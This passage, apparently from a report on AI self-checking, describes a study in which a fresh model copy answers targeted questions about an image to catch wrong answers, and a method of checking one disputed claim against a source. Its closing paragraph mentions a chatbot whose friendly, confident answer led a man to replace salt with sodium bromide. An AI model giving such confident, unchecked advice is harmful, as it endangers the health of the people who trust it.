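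Giving the checker different evidence has the most direct support, because experiments show that it catches errors the same model would otherwise accept. Jin and colleagues turned each disputed answer into a specific question about the image and had a fresh copy of the model answer it without seeing the original answer. In a first trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. A fuller version accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that ignored the original answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly explains that a model can usefully check its own work on long tasks by looking up a source for one disputed claim or recalculating one figure, instead of judging the whole answer again.

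Looking up sodium bromide in a toxicology reference would have been a useful check for the man who replaced salt with it. The search result would not depend on how friendly or confident the chatbot's answer sounded, but the check would still fail if the model misread the entry or did not flag the claim as worth looking up.
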